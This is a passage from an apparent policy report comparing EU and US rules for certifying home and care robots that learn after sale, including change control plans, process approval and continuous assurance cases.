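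The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component for products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices and radio equipment. According to the compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Convenience, automation and assistance to users do not count, so the tap behaviour would have no safety function. But AI meant only for convenience can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission gives the example of fuel-saving software in a gas appliance whose failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. A network that steers a heavy robot through a living room could also be a safety component for this reason.

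### Changes approved in advance

Article 43(4) of the AI Act covers the case where a manufacturer knows it will retrain a detector but not what the new weights will be. High-risk AI normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

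Since the Omnibus, this article no longer applies directly to machinery. The Machinery Regulation has a similar effect because it excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but it requires less detail about the plan. Article 43(4) remains relevant to a care robot that is a medical device. That status depends on whether the maker intends the robot for a medical purpose, such as monitoring a disease.

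The United States has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the manufacturer later makes a change that follows the plan, it does not have to apply again. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
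- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

A plan for a robot that monitors people with epilepsy might allow its manufacturer to retrain the seizure detector on recordings from new homes. The protocol could require that, before the manufacturer releases a new version under the plan, the version detects at least 95 per cent of the seizures in a fixed set of recordings and does no worse than the old version for any age group. If the manufacturer wanted the robot to give medicine as well, it would have to submit a new application, because the plan covers only detection.

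Both approaches move the legal work to the start, but the FDA's gives the regulator more control because the FDA reviews the tests that later versions must pass. Under Article 43(4), the provider determines the changes, and a notified body sees the plan only if it takes part in the device's assessment. The FDA's approach also has the stronger practical record, since the agency has already authorised AI-based devices with such plans. Those devices are mostly software that analyses medical data, so they provide little evidence of how the approach would work for a machine that learns new ways to move around people.

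Neither approach suits open-ended learning. A plan can specify how to retrain a detector because the detector's job stays the same and a fixed set of recordings can test it. But nobody can choose test recordings for a task that the owner has not yet invented, so a plan for taught behaviours would have to specify the permitted template and the check that every new behaviour must pass.

### Approving the process instead of the robot

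The first argument for going further is the number of versions that would need to be examined. Suppose an examination takes three months and the manufacturer improves its detector every month. Even if examiners can work on several versions at once, homes will always have a detector at least three months old. If the newest version corrects a failure to notice people lying on the floor, the delay puts people at risk. Robots that learn separately in thousands of homes would produce more versions than any notified body could examine.

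A regulator could instead approve the process that produces and checks the updates. The regulator would examine the training data, the tests, the limits on learning, the conditions for releasing a version and the procedure for withdrawing it.

European law already has a partial model for this in full quality assurance. The manufacturer has to tell the notified body about planned changes to the quality system, but the body does not examine every unit. This works for design and production, which the manufacturer controls. A robot that learns in a home creates new behaviour outside that control, so the approved process would have to include the checking software on the robot.

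Approving a process also requires a record of why the robot remains safe after each update. Engineers often record these reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. A continuous assurance case stays up to date while the product is in use. For the bathroom rule, the main claim could be that the robot does not enter an occupied bathroom. The evidence could be a proof about the robot's decisions, along with tests of the person detector, and one assumption could be that the bathroom has only one door.

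If the manufacturer retrains the detector, someone has to repeat the tests but can keep the proof. Adding a second door would invalidate the assumption. A fixed certificate would not reflect either change, whereas a well-kept assurance case would show which evidence was missing. Keeping the assurance case accurate is difficult because a program can check whether a test result is out of date, but not whether the engineers forgot an assumption, and a robot may be unable to detect the new door.

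The strongest reason for assessing a robot at a fixed point is that everyone then knows what the examiner approved. A test result applies to a particular version, and an investigator can run that version again after an accident. With process approval, the examiner never sees most of the versions that people use. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault that the process misses, the chance that at least one of 20 updates has one is about 18 per cent. A good process lowers the risk from each update, but the overall risk still grows with the number of updates.

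A fixed assessment also gives the manufacturer less influence over how it is supervised. Under process approval, the company that wants to release an update also runs the tests used to approve it. An outside examiner can inspect the records, but may not notice that the test set has grown easier or that engineers kept testing new versions until one passed by luck. To guard against this, the regulator would need to keep some tests secret, examine a random sample of updates and have the power to stop further releases.

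There is little practical evidence for process approval in robots. Qin and colleagues' admission checks are close to what such a process would need, but they ran only in simulation, and the strict ones seem to have rejected many good upgrades. For now, the evidence better supports limiting process approval to narrow changes with a stable test, such as retraining a detector for the same job, and requiring a fixed assessment when the robot gains a new physical ability or its safety functions change. Because type-examination certificates are limited to five years, each renewal could then be used to examine the combined effect of many small updates that passed individually.
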